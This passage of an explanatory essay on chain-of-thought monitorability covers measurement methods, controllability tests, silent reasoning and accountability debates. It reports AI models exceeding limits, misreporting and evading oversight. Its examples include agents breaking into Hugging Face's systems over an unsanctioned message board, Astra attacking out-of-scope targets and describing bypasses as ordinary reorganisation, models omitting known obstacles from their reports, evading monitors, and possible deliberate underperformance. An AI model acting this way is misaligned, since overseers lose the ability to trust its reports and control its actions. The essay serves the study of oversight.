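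They asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that describe a new model's safety testing), and use them in decisions about training and release. For example, a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training could go back to an earlier version. But they thought a developer might reasonably choose process supervision if it greatly improved a model's behaviour and made the model only slightly harder to monitor.

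They made no recommendation on whether users should see the full chain of thought. Users could report problems in it, but a company whose customers read every line would have a strong motive to train the reasoning to look safe. A requirement to justify reasoning to the public could create the same motive.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In each evaluation, a model performs a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some, researchers introduce a change, such as a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the model's answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts have listed, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor predicts something that researchers can measure, such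 as whether a program cheats on its tests.

A monitor could catch every case of misconduct by flagging everything, so OpenAI's score, g-mean², also accounts for false alarms. In the simplest case, it is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, while one that flags 80 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the innocent ones scores 0.72.

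Tests that use hints need extra care because a model may pick the hinted answer by chance, as probably happened in some of Young's tests. OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 21 runs with the hint and 6 without. The hint's estimated effect is 21/30 − 6/30 = 0.5, so it accounts for about 15 of the 21 answers. Nobody should expect a monitor to find the hint's influence in the other six.

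*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) corrected a flaw in this procedure. Even when a hint has no effect, chance makes the estimate positive on about half of the problems, and OpenAI had kept all of those. Monitors then lost points for failing to find an influence that didn't exist. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to check that the effect is clearly larger than chance, and calculate the score from the other 12. In one training run, monitorability had seemed to fall at later stages. The new method showed that after about 600 steps, hints had a real effect on too few problems for the score to be meaningful.

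In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Extra computing time also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Longer chains of thought were easier to monitor. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its judgement to please the user.

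OpenAI also tried asking models afterwards whether they had used the hint or done anything "sketchy". This helped monitoring, mostly because the model wrote a new chain of thought before it replied. It helped less when the monitor had only the reply. So when someone asks these models for a justification, the answer can be less informative than the private text before it.

OpenAI measures monitorability rather than faithfulness because, according to Guan and colleagues, complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers may not write out that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it.

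*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which an ordinary language model rates how legible a chain of thought is and roughly how much of the necessary reasoning it contains, which the paper calls coverage. Anyone can run this check, and it doesn't require a staged case of misconduct. However, Claude's schoolbook account of how it added 36 and 59 would probably do well on both ratings, even though it doesn't describe the method Claude used.

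At the end of 2025 the results were fairly reassuring. OpenAI had tracked two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that they did little harm to monitorability. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This is a measured example of the loss of capability that critics of readable reasoning predicted. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

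### A sharp change with GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring a model is harder if the model can choose what its reasoning looks like. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability, which it calls controllability. The test gives a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

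Current frontier models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent on following instructions about their own reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1 per cent, the highest in the accompanying paper, and that the models were much better at following instructions about their final output. When told to avoid the word "XOR" in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 used it several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. OpenAI considered the low scores good news, since a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning may also be unable to disguise a plan. But it said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

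Controllability scores rose sharply within six months. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the scores that OpenAI published in September for reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens: 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship. In the earlier research, reinforcement learning had reduced one open model's controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's controllability instead rose during such training, and that the company is still investigating why.

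OpenAI also ran its monitorability evaluations on Astra without encouraging it to hide anything. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra.

| What the monitor reads | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

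The bottom row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's monitors for deployed models read everything. Part of the improvement in the middle row comes from faults in the tests rather than more open behaviour.

Most of the fall in the top row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, and more often writes almost nothing, which leaves a monitor without the evidence it needs. In several environments, the difference largely disappears when the researchers compare long chains of similar length.

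In some environments, though, the chain of thought itself is less informative. In one group of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. An overseer who approved that reason would not be approving the actual cause of the answer. Yet in the same environment, Astra's final answers mentioned the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Young found the reverse in open-weight models, whose final responses left out most of what the models acknowledged in their chains of thought. The chain of thought therefore isn't always more revealing than the final answer.

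In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. It still makes monitoring harder, because Astra's description, though also easy to read, doesn't mention that a restriction was bypassed.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to. The company stresses that its concerns come largely from such tests, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both claims may be true, but a developer who can see less of a model's reasoning has less evidence about why the model behaves well.

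Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's November system card, quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. OpenAI also found that the two GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is a flaw in the justification they give regardless of what the chain of thought contains.

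### Reasoning that stays inside the network

Astra could still do far more tasks than earlier models could when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of the tasks it can do without written reasoning, measured by how long they take people, may have grown about tenfold.

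Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. If it can't do this in one pass through the network, it may write 340 + 68 = 408, which shows the method. If it can, it may write only 408. A reader who can multiply loses little, because they can work out the product themselves. But if a model can also decide in one pass to favour a loan applicant, it need not leave any trace of that decision, and the reader can't work out the motive on their own.

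OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) examined four parts of a model's development: pretraining (the initial training to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data that other models generated. The researchers measured how capable a model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain of thought it writes.

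They found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. Their measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens.

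OpenAI has also published the perplexity of its models over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the data as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. That improvement coincides with the recent growth in silent reasoning, although the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. If the two trends are connected, the growth in silent reasoning will be hard to avoid, because developers want pretraining to improve prediction.

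OpenAI describes both of its measures as imperfect proxies. A test of silent reasoning measures what a model can do without writing, but not what it leaves out when it can write. A highly capable model might still think aloud by habit. A test of controllability measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its text, which doesn't establish that it can hide a purpose or that it has one to hide. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in some of the tests. A low controllability score is also limited evidence, because the Gemini model in the loan experiment conveyed nationality through tone without any instruction to control its wording.

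Even so, OpenAI concludes that the two proxies together indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The direct tests of Astra support this, since monitorability fell when both proxies rose. But all of this evidence comes from one company's models, and other developers may make different choices.

Cost also encourages silent reasoning. Inc. Russia points out that a small model with long chains of thought is easier to check, but a company that handles millions of requests pays for every extra word. Ivan asked Ought why maintainers would keep to a rule that reduces performance, and the same question applies to a rule that costs them money.

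A change in architecture may be a further cause. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before they produce each token of the chain of thought. If so, more processing can happen between written words, which is where Byrnes located the weakness of any scheme based on readable steps. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't account for the rise in controllability. That leaves open whether they contributed to the growth in silent reasoning, and OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes do increase it.

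Gizmodo, discussing a report on Astra in *The Information*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that called chains of thought fragile. The paper suggested that developers considering a new architecture weigh the loss of monitorability and explain their decision in the system card, but it did not ask them to reject every new architecture.

### Leaving the chain of thought ungraded

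OpenAI's main way to protect the chain of thought is to avoid rewarding or penalising it. The company does this because a model penalised for incriminating thoughts could stop writing them and carry on misbehaving, as Baker's experiment illustrated. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space where a model can think without punishment.

OpenAI's wording of the rule varies. In March 2026, it described a commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. In April, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company aims to avoid "strong" pressure of this kind. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading. A small amount of such grading would break the March commitment but might be consistent with both later statements.

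In one respect, this rule is almost the opposite of requiring AI to justify its reasoning. Training rewards the model for its result, and people or monitors read the reasoning without scoring it. Because the model isn't directly rewarded for pleasing those readers, an admission or an innocent account in its reasoning is better evidence of what it is doing. But the rule also gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable, and it leaves in place the incentive to cheat on results, which Ought and Karnofsky wanted to remove.

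A developer could combine the two approaches, much as Kirchner and colleagues suggested, by rewarding only the final justification and leaving the chain of thought ungraded. If the same model writes both, the separation won't be complete, because training on the justification also changes the weights that produce the chain of thought.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a third option, which is to reward reasoning for being informative instead of for looking good. They add a stage of training that rewards mutual information between the chain of thought C and the model's output Y:

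I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the chain, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model gives safe and unsafe answers equally often, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A chain that always reveals which answer is coming removes the whole bit, while a chain that would look the same in both cases removes none.

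This reward needs no monitor, so the model can't earn it by learning to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less monitorable, one of them by training against a monitor, and it improved monitorability in all three. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models that hadn't been altered this way. This is encouraging evidence that grading the chain of thought doesn't always make it less trustworthy. But a chain can still predict an answer without explaining it. For example, "I will refuse this loan" strongly predicts the decision but doesn't reveal that nationality was the reason.

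### What outsiders learned by reading

An important test of written reasoning came from a real security incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which OpenAI invited to investigate, reported in August that around 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

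A record of network traffic could have shown most of what the agents did, but their writing helped outsiders work out why. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, preventing a repeat would take more than better protection for the answers.

The texts also showed that the agents did not all reason alike. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* describes some that set up ways to observe a presumed grader to help the others, although this could end their own runs. One of them wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Others declined to take part in what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking". That remark is strong evidence that at least one agent had enough information to recognise the act as out of bounds, which a log of its actions might not have revealed.

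The article warns against reading loyalty or fear into such words, since a system optimising for a good score may conceal a shortcut simply because that helps its score. Some of what investigators read was messages between agents, which served their own purpose, so not all of it is evidence about private reasoning. Yet the agents had little obvious reason to invent incriminating motives. The case suggests that writing never meant as a justification can be very useful to people who want to know the reasons for an action. If the same agents had done that thinking silently, METR would have had much less evidence.

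Outside testers made similar use of Astra's reasoning. AISI gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated world, and it sometimes attacked targets outside the scope of its task. In selected runs where such attacks were especially likely, Astra considered the scope in its chain of thought every time, so the violations weren't simply oversights. But it also often considered, sometimes correctly, that the world might be simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions, and couldn't determine it from the reasoning alone.

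Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Partly because of this, and because it had only three days, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Apollo couldn't make the same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to that model's chain of thought.

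### Who is owed an explanation

The incidents of 2026 have turned this into an argument about accountability. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of scrutability. They begin with the Hugging Face attack and similar cases at other companies, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

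The argument is persuasive because blame usually depends on reasons as well as harm. Someone investigating the false tip would want to know whether the model mistook the police department for part of a test, followed a badly worded instruction, or pursued a goal that its training had encouraged. Each would be a different fault, and perhaps a different party would be responsible. If the reasoning is missing, the developer can truthfully say that it doesn't know why its system acted as it did. The people affected must then either accept that answer or hold the developer responsible whatever the reason was. Holding the developer responsible would preserve some accountability, but people still wouldn't know what to repair.

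Readable reasoning doesn't help outsiders if only the developer can read it. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, complains that users of OpenAI's o3 model tended to see only a sanitised summary of its chain of thought. The post argues that this is more than a technical choice, because it determines whether users and outside auditors can understand how the system reasons. Korbak and colleagues worry about pressure to make chains of thought look safe, which is a good reason not to show them to every user. It's a weaker reason to withhold them from auditors, who have less influence on sales.

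OpenAI replies that it can compensate with other checks. It regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. In the Astra card, it says that monitorability need not come from the chain of thought. The alternatives it names are "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct, and monitoring of internal activations. It also says that it won't accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit it doesn't specify, unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

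OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, describes three ways to check what models do. Fixed tests track known faults from one model to the next, observation of real use covers a wider range of situations, and AI agents search for misconduct that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI accepts that each has limitations, such as that models may recognise a fixed test. In one of its studies, models that reasoned a lot about how they were being graded surprised the researchers by respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

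Checks on behaviour seem adequate for the most visible harms. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive actions would look suspicious even to a monitor that couldn't read the model's reasoning. Behavioural checks are much weaker when the same action could be innocent or not. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does badly at safety research, where people can't tell from its results alone whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose. People most need the model's reasons in such cases. Monitoring activations might eventually make up for this weakness, but interpretability methods still leave much of a network unexplained.

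Outsiders can't yet confirm most of this. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Korbak and Balesni, around the start of October, which made the issue more sensitive. Understanding AI reports that the three had raised concerns about keeping AI systems legible. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute its account.

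On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements allowing Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect what readers can conclude.
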